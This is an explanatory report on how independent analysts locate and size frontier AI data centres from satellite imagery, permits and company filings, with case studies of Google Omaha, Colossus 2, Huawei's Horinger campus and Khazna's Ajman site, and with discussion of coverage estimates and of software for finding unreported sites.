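# Can independent analysts verify where frontier AI is being developed?

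## What there is to find, and what it means to verify it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train each model by running huge amounts of text and images through it and repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters, which can number in the trillions. Training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips sit in data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city. These buildings are far easier to observe from outside than the software running in them.

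Several groups now watch these buildings without official access. An open-source analyst, in this sense, is someone outside government and the AI companies who uses only sources that anyone may lawfully obtain or buy, such as satellite images, building permits, customs records and news reports. (The term is unrelated to open-source software.) Verification usually implies more than studying public sources. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines it as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and includes the location and quantity of computing hardware among the things a party could verify. The Board had audits, whistleblowers and monitoring devices in mind. An outside analyst has none of these, and can only check what a company or government states, or fails to state, against the public traces it cannot avoid leaving.

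### Why frontier training has needed large sites

A training cluster is a group of AI chips linked closely enough to train one model together, which is necessary because no single chip can hold a frontier model. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), an analysis for the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how developers divide the work in several ways at once. The chips inside one server split the arithmetic of every layer of the model, so they exchange results constantly. Neighbouring servers each take a different group of layers and pass their output along. Larger groups of servers, called islands, each work through different data with a full copy of the model, and need only add up their results at the end of each training step. A step may last a couple of seconds, and a single slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

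Those links cost more over longer distances. Optical equipment that reaches about 50 metres is fairly cheap. Equipment that reaches from 500 metres to 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much, and beyond that the price rises more than tenfold. Because of this, when several companies raced to pass 100,000 chips in 2024, each planned to put its chips on one campus. They generally planned to use several buildings there, because no single building then had enough spare power.

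The sites have kept growing since. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20,000 chips of an older type 90 to 100 days to train. Patel and Nishball estimated that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do the same training in four days. The computing that goes into frontier models grows about fivefold a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public catalogue of such sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

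This concentration comes from engineering and cost considerations, and it is loosening. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reported that Google DeepMind had trained a model across four separate regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary links between data centres can supply. That model had 12 billion parameters, against the 1.8 trillion that Patel and Nishball give for GPT-4, so the experiment was some way from a frontier run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* proposes a design for a much larger run, spread over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. In November 2025 the institute's best guess was still that single-site training would remain the norm for two years, though it called this far from clear. By July 2026 Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the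 research organisation RAND, wrote that developers had needed a single site "until recently". If they are right, a company may train a single model at several sites.

### From chips to megawatts

Analysts measure sites in two currencies, computing capacity and electrical power, and much of their work consists of changing one into the other.

The unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. To convert a different chip, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the number format that most frontier training runs appear to use, by the H100's 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Because the conversion uses peak speed, a site's total is an upper limit on the computing it can do. Patel and Nishball found that in 2024 AI companies were getting at most about 35% of that peak in very large training runs.

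IT power is what the servers (including their chips), network switches and storage draw. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is peak facility power divided by peak IT power. The PUE that companies publish is normally an annual average, which tends to be a little lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

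The table below shows the calculation for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, using Patel and Nishball's figures in the first three rows and Epoch AI's PUE values in the last.

| Layer | Watts per chip | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | 700 | 70 MW |
| Plus the rest of its server (about 575 W) | 1,275 | about 128 MW |
| Plus switches, storage and other equipment (about 10%) | about 1,400 | about 140 MW of IT power |
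| Times a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 | about 1,680 to 1,960 | about 170 to 195 MW of facility power |

Patel and Nishball round their total up to about 150 MW. In its older database of chip clusters, Epoch AI multiplied the chip's 700 watts by 1.82, a method that would give 127 MW here. The range of 130 to 150 MW thus comes mostly from how much equipment outside the servers each analyst counts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) site uses about as much electricity as a million American homes.

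In practice analysts mostly work backwards, estimating a site's power from what they can see or read and then inferring how many chips that power could supply. To do this they have to know or guess which chips are inside, and the type of chip makes a large difference to the result. In its catalogue, Epoch AI gives Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, the most IT power of any, 1,037 MW, and a capacity of 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, Tennessee, has less power, 946 MW, but more computing capacity, 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 MW of IT power for AI, close to a third of Colossus 2's, but only about 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do much less work per watt.

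These megawatt figures all describe capacity. Epoch AI estimates that sites consume 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, so an electricity bill, if an analyst obtained one, would make a site look smaller than it is.

### Four questions in one

"Where is frontier AI being developed?" contains four questions, and an analyst can answer one of them well while knowing nothing about the next.

An analyst has verified that a site exists when a sceptic with the same evidence would reach the same conclusion. This requires the site's coordinates and evidence that the building there is an AI data centre, not a warehouse, a factory or a data centre for ordinary web services. Identifying the building is harder than locating it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought satellite images were unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from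 others. Epoch AI is more hopeful, because a rack of modern AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts where an ordinary rack uses about 10, and removing that much heat generally takes large outdoor equipment.

Verifying a site's size means estimating it in megawatts or H100-equivalents with a realistic error range, and having a record of checking such estimates against reliable figures from elsewhere, such as a permit or a company's own count of its chips. How narrow the range has to be depends on who is using the estimate. An error of 30% would hardly matter to a town worried about its water supply, but it could change whether a site is judged to be above or below a legal limit.

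The third question, attribution, is who uses a site and for what. The company that owns the chips is often not the one that uses them. At a site under construction in New Mexico, for instance, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location may not show who uses it, since customers can rent many machines remotely. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not identify the tenant, because rental deals are often secret. A full answer names both the owner and the user, and gives the user's rough share of the site and the period of use.

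Some data centers are now so large that finding one reveals little about what is being trained there. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. It could also complete none, since the same chips can run experiments or answer the public's queries. Full verification would tie a particular model to a particular site and period. Establishing that a site does any training at all would be a weaker but still useful result. The evidence on the Horinger campus does not establish even that. Cottier and Bye infer from Huawei's documentation that its servers suit both training and everyday use of large models, but this does not show how they have been used.

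The questions do not always come up in this order. When a company releases a model, the public learns who trained it but may not learn where.

### Confirmation and search

Confirmation means checking and measuring a site whose approximate location analysts already know, while search means looking for sites without being told where to look. Both can use the same satellite images, and it is easy to mistake success at confirmation for success at search.

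Epoch AI's discovery of an Amazon site in Mississippi shows the difference between confirming a site and finding one without a tip-off. The New York Times had reported that Amazon had data centres in the state, and Epoch AI's analysts read that some were in Madison County. They looked over the county, saw a large, freshly cleared area, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled those at an Amazon site they had studied in Indiana. This took skill, but it was confirmation, because it started from a tip-off, meaning information from outside the images about where to look. Without one, the analysts would have had roughly 3,000 American counties to choose from.

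Analysts can confirm sites one at a time, but a search for hidden sites has to meet a much stricter standard. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that such a search succeeds only when no facility above the chosen size remains unknown. A list of discoveries can't show this by itself, so analysts also need an independent estimate of the world's total AI computing capacity. Coverage is the share of that total that a public catalogue accounts for. Epoch AI estimates the total from chip sales, and on 3 December 2026 it put its own coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

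Much of the other 54% is probably in buildings whose owners made no effort to conceal them. Epoch AI's catalogue concentrates on big sites, is largely American, and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024.

An undeclared site is one that its owner has neither announced nor reported to whoever is entitled to know. Some undeclared sites are merely unannounced. Their owners have issued no press release, but the chillers stand in the open and the permits may be on a county website. Others are deliberately hidden, and their owners work to conceal the signs that analysts look for. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares three ways of hiding a site: putting the machines under the sea, putting them in mines or excavated cavities, and disguising the site as an ordinary industrial building. The disguise has the lowest barrier, since deliveries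 and staff movements look normal. A factory can plausibly hold a large cluster, as xAI was openly converting an old one in Memphis in 2024. The success rates that analysts report nearly all come from sites whose owners were not trying to hide them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors knew of every data centre, a state could still use one for undeclared work. They therefore treat hidden sites and undeclared use of known sites as separate things to rule out. In their scheme, satellite images and open sources only supplement stronger methods.

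### The analysts, and who wants their findings

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed open catalogue. It began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and has since grown to 99, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. SemiAnalysis sells broader coverage to its clients. It says it has analysed over 3,500 data centres in North America and tracks selected projects elsewhere by satellite. Its work counts as open-source here because anyone can buy it, though a reader who has not paid cannot check it.

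The Federation of American Scientists came to this subject from nuclear weapons, which it has tracked from public evidence for years (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements about two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and Colossus in Memphis, with satellite images and finds inconsistencies. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's catalogue, so agreement between the two organisations is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

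Journalists supply many of the tip-offs and sometimes do the analysis themselves, but the public record limits what they can find. *There’s an awful lot we don’t know about data centers* (Yglesias, 2026) describes an article he abandoned because he could not find out how many data centres the United States had built in 2025. Communities near proposed sites have started to use their own kind of tracker. *Who’s Building That Data Center?* (Bartz, 2026) describes Powered By Who, a map of American projects that marks each as proposed, contested, under construction or operating.

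These audiences need different things, and some are harder to serve than others. Residents generally know where the site is and want to confirm its size, its demand for power and water, and whether the company is keeping to its permits. Investors and rival AI companies want to know how fast building is going, and a good sample is often enough for them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* also quotes Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI on a wider public, the many people who argue about AI's future without insiders' proprietary data.

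Officials who enforce American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, need attribution because a chip in one country may serve a customer in another. If states ever agreed to limit AI training, they would need the most verification. They would need search, to confirm that no large site was missing from the list, and they would also need to know what the known sites were running. They would have to establish both about governments that had a reason to hide the answers.

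## Measuring known sites from satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI measures most of its sites by identifying this equipment and calculating how much heat it could remove. Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media that the team often has little direct information about a site's power, and that cooling is a useful clue.

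### From fans to megawatts

Analysts start from a location they already have from a news report, a company announcement or their own earlier research, and first check that the building is an AI data centre. Epoch AI looks for three kinds of equipment that rarely occur together at a warehouse or a factory. Cooling units are rectangles on the roof or around the walls, with fans on top that sometimes look like dark holes. Backup generators, usually diesel, form a row of rectangles beside the building. In the United States, the substation that connects the site to the grid looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it.

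The visible signs of a data centre vary from country to country. In China, the substation is often inside a building, with only the cables showing. The Federation of American Scientists notes that substations may also be indoors in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and that a substation next to a data hall may serve a neighbouring site instead. A big building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse.

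Next the analysts work out which kind of cooling they are looking at, because the kinds differ greatly in how much heat each fan can remove. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few large fans. An air-cooled chiller passes the heat to a refrigerant and blows air over it with many small fans. Each chiller at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 24 of them. The analysts count the units, count and measure the fans, and measure the floor space that each unit takes up. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI has fitted formulas that turn these measurements into the amount of heat one unit can remove, in megawatts. The rest is arithmetic:

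IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies, so it must be somewhat larger than the computers alone would need. The cooling overhead accounts for this and is a number between 1 and the peak PUE.

Epoch AI illustrates the method with a building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. This can be checked against a permit document that lists the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. Engineers allow three gallons a minute for each "ton" of cooling-tower capacity, so the flow corresponds to 48,160 tons. At 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts, per ton, that is 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the image-based estimate.

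The conversion assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower, the drop needed for three gallons a minute to remove 15,000 British thermal units an hour. That drop is an industry convention, and the permit figure is also nominal. The estimate from the image therefore matches the towers' rated capacity, which may differ from the heat they remove on any given day.

Rated cooling capacity can also differ widely from IT power. If the cooling overhead is between 1 and 1.2, a capacity of 210.5 MW should mean 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), the site's entry in the catalogue, lists each completed building at only 79 MW, and its summary does not explain the gap. Google may keep some of the towers in reserve, or may have sized them for equipment that will arrive later. An analyst with only the image and the formula would have estimated the building's IT power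 at more than twice the catalogue's figure.

### From megawatts to chips

To get from power to chips, Epoch AI divides the IT power by the power that each chip accounts for once its share of the server, the network and the storage is included:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The IT overhead, which covers everything outside the AI servers, is 1.14 for all chips. For servers without Nvidia chips, a single factor of 1.74 covers both overheads. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the site's H100-equivalents.

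Satellite images don't show which chip to use in the formula. Sometimes the company has announced it. Otherwise, Epoch AI infers the chip from its estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, assuming that a chip starts work about three months after its sale. For example, it assumes that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mixture of the sixth and seventh generations of Google's own chips, and that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia's B200.

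Estimates of a building's computing power depend heavily on which chips it is assumed to hold. Epoch AI assigns the same 79 MW to every building at Google's Omaha site, but its computing estimates vary tenfold, entirely because of its assumptions about chips. It credits the first building, which it believes opened in April 2024, with 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second, from November 2024, with 48,000, and the third, from June 2026, with 111,000. For two buildings that Google has not begun to build, it projects 304,000 and 401,000. If a company filled a new building with old chips, or replaced the chips in an old one, the cooling count would stay about the same.

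### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI has a reliable outside figure for cooling capacity in two cases, one of them Omaha, and its estimates were almost exact in both. In other cases it has a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and its model's results fell between 77% and 118% of that value. More generally, it estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 100 MW would have a four-in-five chance of being between about 71 and 140 MW.

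Those figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. Its largest error was originally higher, but Epoch AI then adjusted the model, partly on theoretical grounds and partly to fit the same reference data. The range of 77% to 118% therefore comes from cases used to adjust the model, and a new site could easily fall outside it. Product specifications also show that a cooling unit's true capacity can be twice the model's prediction or half of it, depending on how its owner runs it. Analysts can't tell from satellite images how fast the fans are meant to turn.

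A better test would be a site where outsiders published an estimate before the owner published a figure. Colossus 2 in Memphis comes close. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers there and put their capacity at roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counts 121 chillers in an image from 8 September and also arrives at 200 MW. SpaceX later stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that the site's first cluster had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power".

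The 200 MW estimated from the images is 5% below the 210 MW of compute power, but the two numbers measure slightly different things. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers alone, which makes the IT power 210 × 1.14, or 239 MW. If the 200 MW also means IT power, it is 16% too low, and an analyst relying only on the images would have inferred about 92,000 chips instead of the actual 110,000. That is a good result for a method based on counting equipment in a photograph. However, Elon Musk had already posted about the number of chips, so the estimate was not blind. For the much larger site of June 2026, Epoch AI calculated from the cooling equipment that it could support about 850 MW. This was also too low, by 10%, compared with the 946 MW implied by the company's filing, which the analysts had already seen.

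Errors of this size matter little when the claim being tested is far from the truth. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested Colossus 2 had only 350 MW of cooling, despite claims that it had reached 1 GW. Even if the true capacity was double the estimate, the largest error the specifications allow, the site would have had only 700 MW.

Analysts can narrow the range of power estimates by combining sources. At Abilene, Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's facility power, some from company statements and others from its own cooling and chip models. They run from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The range is wider when there are fewer sources. For the original Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

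The largest known mistake came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook rows of large fans for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which do not evaporate water and remove much less heat for their size. The analysts saw that the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned why. They might not have noticed a 50% overestimate, because the result would have been realistic.

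Some buildings can't be measured with the cooling model. Amazon's standard data halls have no obvious fans outside, but they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs itself. Permits and company statements are the main evidence of these halls' size. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Until then, a lack of visible cooling is weak evidence that a building contains no AI chips.

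### Huawei's Horinger campus

Every check described so far comes from the United States, where analysts can compare their estimates with permits and stock-market filings. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is harder to check. The site is publicly known. An official ceremony marked the start of work in October 2023, and Huawei's documentation describes the servers there. But Huawei has published no total that would settle how many chips are running, so Cottier and Bye had to estimate the number in steps.

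The campus has three zones, called West, South and North, with nearly identical three-storey buildings in each. An image from 18 August 2026 shows dense rows of cooling towers and chillers on the South zone's roofs. In the North zone, one roof has three towers and a few small chillers, and another has no cooling equipment that the analysts could see. The North zone's roofs had not changed for at least six months, so these buildings were not just waiting for equipment to be delivered. Racks of AI chips give off much more heat than ordinary racks, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out.

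This inference is reasonable, but Amazon's halls show that sparse cooling does not always mean few chips. If Huawei does run AI chips in the North zone, the estimate is too low.

That left four buildings that looked complete, two in the South zone and two in the West. The analysts used the cooling model to estimate their total IT power at 286 MW. They then looked for signs of which buildings were running. Some of the cooling tower fans had coloured "ghosts" beside them. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. An image from another date showed what looked like water vapour above a tower.

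Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates each building from signs like these. It counts the first building in the West zone as running from June 2025, when an image showed moving fans. The first building in the South zone had its towers by March 2026, but there was a crane over it and no vapour, so the analysts did not count it as running until May, when they saw moving fans and cars parked outside. They count a second South zone building from August. The fourth building showed no activity in any image, so they relied on a local government notice of a "completion acceptance filing" in September and allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers.

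The federation is more pessimistic about such evidence. Its study concludes that satellite images are better for monitoring construction than operation, because parked vehicles may be the only visible activity once a site is running. The Horinger images show that sharp pictures can reveal a little more, but they establish only that the cooling was on when the satellite passed over, not how hard the computers were working.

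Epoch AI found three running buildings. To allow for empty racks, it multiplied each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger district. The catalogue therefore lists the campus at 170 MW today, although its four buildings could support 286 MW. Applying the same percentage to all four gives about 217 MW, almost exactly what the catalogue expects once the last one opens.

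The number of chips comes from separate evidence, estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time. Cottier and Bye assumed four months between sale and use, and worked out which chips Huawei would have had available when each building opened. They estimate that the first building got mostly Ascend 910C chips and some of the older 910B, and that the others got only the 910C, for a total of about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B. Disclosures from Huawei suggest that a 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the 910C chips account for about 80,000 of the campus's 81,000 H100-equivalents.

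| Step | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which zones hold AI servers | West and South | Images of cooling equipment, Huawei's documentation |
| Full IT power of the four buildings | 286 MW | Images and the cooling model |
| Buildings now running | Three | Images of fans, vapour and finished construction |
| Share of racks in use | About 76% | A reported figure for the whole district |
| IT power now in use | 170 MW | The previous three steps combined |
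| Types and number of chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Sales estimates and an assumed four-month delay |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Huawei's disclosures about its chips' speed |

Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger's capacity. The top is nearly four times the bottom, a much wider spread than the factor of 1.4 either way that Epoch AI reports for power alone. Even at the top of the interval, though, the campus would have only about 13% of the capacity that Colossus 2 had at the time.

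They also checked whether the total was plausible. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would have used about 11% of them by August, which seems believable for one of China's largest sites. But the same sales estimates were used to estimate the chip count, so this check can reveal an absurd result but not a mistake in those estimates. No outside figure has yet confirmed the estimated megawatts or chip count.

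### Dating construction, and catching a company out

Satellite images are more reliable for dating construction than for estimating power capacity. An analyst can date a roof from one image taken before it was built and one taken after, and the uncertainty is the time between them. The Federation of American Scientists used this method to check a company's public statements at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna is building a 100 MW data centre with 20 halls of 5 MW each.

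Khazna announced the project on 15 October 2024. *Khazna announces the UAE's first AI-optimised data center* (2024), published by EtihadWE, the utility that will supply the power, reports that the company had already broken ground, would finish in 15 months and would have the site running by the third quarter of 2025. These dates conflict, since 15 months from October 2024 is January 2026. A free satellite image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from November shows that the line was the start of a road, which confirms that the company had broken ground.

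Satellite images contradict Khazna's statement in April 2025 that the steel structures were "now complete". Gulf Construction carried the statement, which also gave December 2026 as the due date for the first phase. An image from 3 April, 18 days before the statement, shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground in the eastern part of the site. A great deal of steel might have gone up in those 18 days, but images from 28 May and 10 June show work still going on at foundation level. The steel was nearing completion only in late August, and even then part of the eastern end had none.

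The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but on any ordinary reading the press release was wrong by at least four months. The images also showed that the original opening date could not be met. By October 2025, S&P Global (2025) was reporting that the site would open in the second half of 2026. The federation's rule of thumb of 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning would have suggested a similar date from the start.

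The 100 MW figure in the Ajman study comes from the company, and the images neither confirm nor contradict it. The federation suggests that photographs taken after the foundations are laid but before the roof is fitted might show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. This would give an estimate of capacity that does not depend on the cooling, but the federation has not yet tried it.

Analysts find it harder to tell when a site begins operating than when its roof was completed. Moving fans are good evidence of operation, but analysts cannot always see them. At Omaha, Epoch AI counted the first building as operational from April 2024 because its roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around it had looked finished for five. That date rests on an educated guess about how long Google takes to install servers, and it could be off by months.

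Forecasts are less reliable still. When Epoch AI launched its catalogue in November 2025, it expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in February 2026 and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to do so in May. Colossus 2 had only 490 MW of IT power in April, which is under 700 MW of facility power even with generous overheads. It passed 1 gigawatt around June. Prometheus still has only 676 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's latest overview, or roughly 810 to 950 MW for the whole site. The longer-range forecast was more accurate. At launch, Epoch AI predicted 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 in 2026, and the overview now lists 1.475 million. It also lists 1,246 MW of IT power for the site, up from 946 MW in August, which puts Colossus 2 ahead of Amazon's New Carlisle site on that measure too.

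Some projections rest on very little evidence. The last two buildings in the Omaha forecast would supply more than three-quarters of the site's eventual computing capacity, but so far only the land has been cleared, and Google could decide not to build them. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, images showed that Microsoft had paused work on the second phase in January 2025, which no one could have learned from the plans.

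### What the images cost

The image resolution an analyst needs, and its price, depend on the question. Resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image. Free images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 metres per pixel, enough to show land clearing and the outlines of buildings. According to the Federation of American Scientists, telling generators, substations and cooling equipment apart takes 50 centimetres or better. The small fans on an air-cooled chiller become distinct only below about 30 centimetres, and an analyst needs to see them to use the cooling model for that kind of unit.

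SkyFi, which resells images from many satellites, sets minimum orders that matter more than its price per square kilometre (*Pricing*, 2025). A customer has to buy at least 5 square kilometres of an existing image and at least 25 of a new one, even if the data centre covers only one.

| What the analyst wants to see | Resolution needed | Cheapest existing image | Cheapest new image |
|---|---|---|---|
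| Land clearing, outlines of buildings | 10 m | Free | Free (regular Sentinel-2 passes) |
| Generators, substations, cooling towers | 50 cm or better | $40 | $300 |
| Fans on air-cooled chillers | 30 cm or better | About $113 to $175 | $750 |

Other sellers have different prices and minimum orders. SkyWatch, which supplies most of Epoch AI's images, charges from $19 per square kilometre for existing images at 30 to 49 centimetres. Its 15-centimetre images start at $25 with a minimum of one square kilometre, so an image of a small site can cost as little as $25. Land Info's *Imagery Pricing* (2026) sets a minimum of 25 square kilometres even for existing images from the American company Vantor, and adds 80% for recent or new 30-centimetre images of places in high demand. The investigative group Bellingcat's guide for researchers lists new images at $200 to $750, which agrees with SkyFi's prices.

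The federation calls recent high-resolution images "often prohibitively expensive", at hundreds to several thousand dollars each. That is fair for a residents' group or a student, but less so for an institute. Epoch AI lists seven high-resolution images for Horinger and five each for Omaha and Colossus 2. At SkyFi's minimum prices, seven images at 30 centimetres would cost about $800 if all of them already existed and $5,250 if the buyer had to commission every one. At those prices, five images for each of Epoch AI's 99 sites would cost between about $56,000 and $370,000. The Ajman study used only free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2. It could not choose their dates, which is why its record has no image between November 2024 and April 2025.

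Satellites usually pass over a site often enough for this work. Airbus advertises daily visits to any place on Earth by its two 30-centimetre satellites, and Planet's 50-centimetre *SkySat* satellites can return up to ten times a day. Cloud can still spoil an image, and often does in rainy regions. People who can interpret the images may be scarcer than the images themselves. The federation's author, a trained analyst with years of experience, describes the skill as a barrier to newcomers. The Fairwater mistake suggests that even a specialist team needs time to learn what each kind of cooling looks like.

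### How much of the total these sites represent

Measuring one site well reveals only a little about global computing capacity, so coverage also matters. In November 2025, the 13 sites in Epoch AI's first catalogue held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, or about 15%. By 16 September 2026, the catalogue covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the worldwide total, slightly below December's 46%.

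The rise from 15% to 46% in 13 months is large enough to be real, even though the number of chips in the world was also growing. The last two percentage points of that rise are too small to be treated as real, because the uncertainty interval for the December figure is much wider, from 30% to 79%.

Coverage is calculated by dividing the capacity of the catalogued sites by an estimated world total, and both figures are uncertain. Errors in the cooling model and in the guesses about chips affect the first, while the second depends on estimates of how many chips each manufacturer has sold. The two figures also aren't independent, because Epoch AI uses its estimates of who bought which chips to decide what is inside many of the buildings. Adding very large sites raises coverage the most for the money, but a year of work has already added most of the famous ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites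 under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing. Each of these costs about as much to photograph as a gigawatt campus, and analysts must already know where it is.

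## Searching images for sites nobody has reported

The analysts who measured Omaha, Colossus 2 and Horinger knew roughly where to look before they bought any images. Analysts searching for unreported sites don't have that information. Catalogues of data centres have grown quickly, and analysts are finding the sites mostly in written sources rather than by scanning satellite images.

### How catalogued sites came to light

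Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other organisations' databases and its own earlier list of chip clusters. OpenAI's site in Abilene was already on that list. The data firm Aterio reported the Goodnight site, which the developer Crusoe is building, and the New York Times supplied the lead for Amazon's sites in Mississippi.

In the Mississippi case, the tip-off narrowed the analysts' search to Madison County. Scanning sometimes fails even over an area that small. In those cases, Epoch AI uses AI tools to look for a document, such as a permit, that gives a more exact address.

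The catalogue does include some sites that analysts noticed in an image before they had read about them. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in a business park at New Albany, Ohio, the team came across Amazon and Microsoft sites close by. This is the closest Epoch AI's account comes to a successful search, but the team was only looking at New Albany because of Meta's project. A business park that already has one giant data centre is much more likely to contain another than a random stretch of Ohio, so looking around every known site is a sensible way to find more and takes little effort, though it would miss a site that stands alone.

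Other trackers also begin with documents. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that data centres, unlike power plants, have no public queue that the company could download. Developers often work for as long as they can through holding companies with uninformative names, such as Wildcat LLC for Meta. Many planned sites are still fields, so a tracker that reads filings can list a project before there is anything to photograph.

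*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used images only at the last step. It matched a set of known addresses to building outlines in OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, and then used aerial photographs to check that each building could reasonably be a data centre. The paper warns that the photographs may be out of date and may not show some new sites. This is a bigger problem for someone searching for unreported sites, who has no permit to show that a photograph is too old and so would miss the site.

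### Teaching software to recognise a data centre

No team can inspect every large building in a country closely, so a search would need software to narrow the candidates first. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published Data Center Classifier, a program that sorts satellite images of buildings into data centres and everything else. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on it to estimate what satellites can detect. They report that it recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW, roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need. It missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. A note in Clymer's data describes the smallest as a small university cluster.

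The value of the perfect score above 10 MW depends on how many sites it covers, and Koopmanschap and Barten's account does not include the number. If there were ten, a program that misses a quarter of all large sites would still have had about a 5% chance of finding them all. The same would be true of a program that misses 10% if there were 30 sites, or 3% if there were 100. The largest site the program missed had 3.2 MW, and the sample had no sites between that and 10 MW, so the results don't show where in that range the program begins to fail.

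Their account gives no false-alarm rate either, the share of ordinary buildings that the program wrongly labelled as data centres. A hit rate means little without it, because a program that labelled every building a data centre would also find every site above 10 MW.

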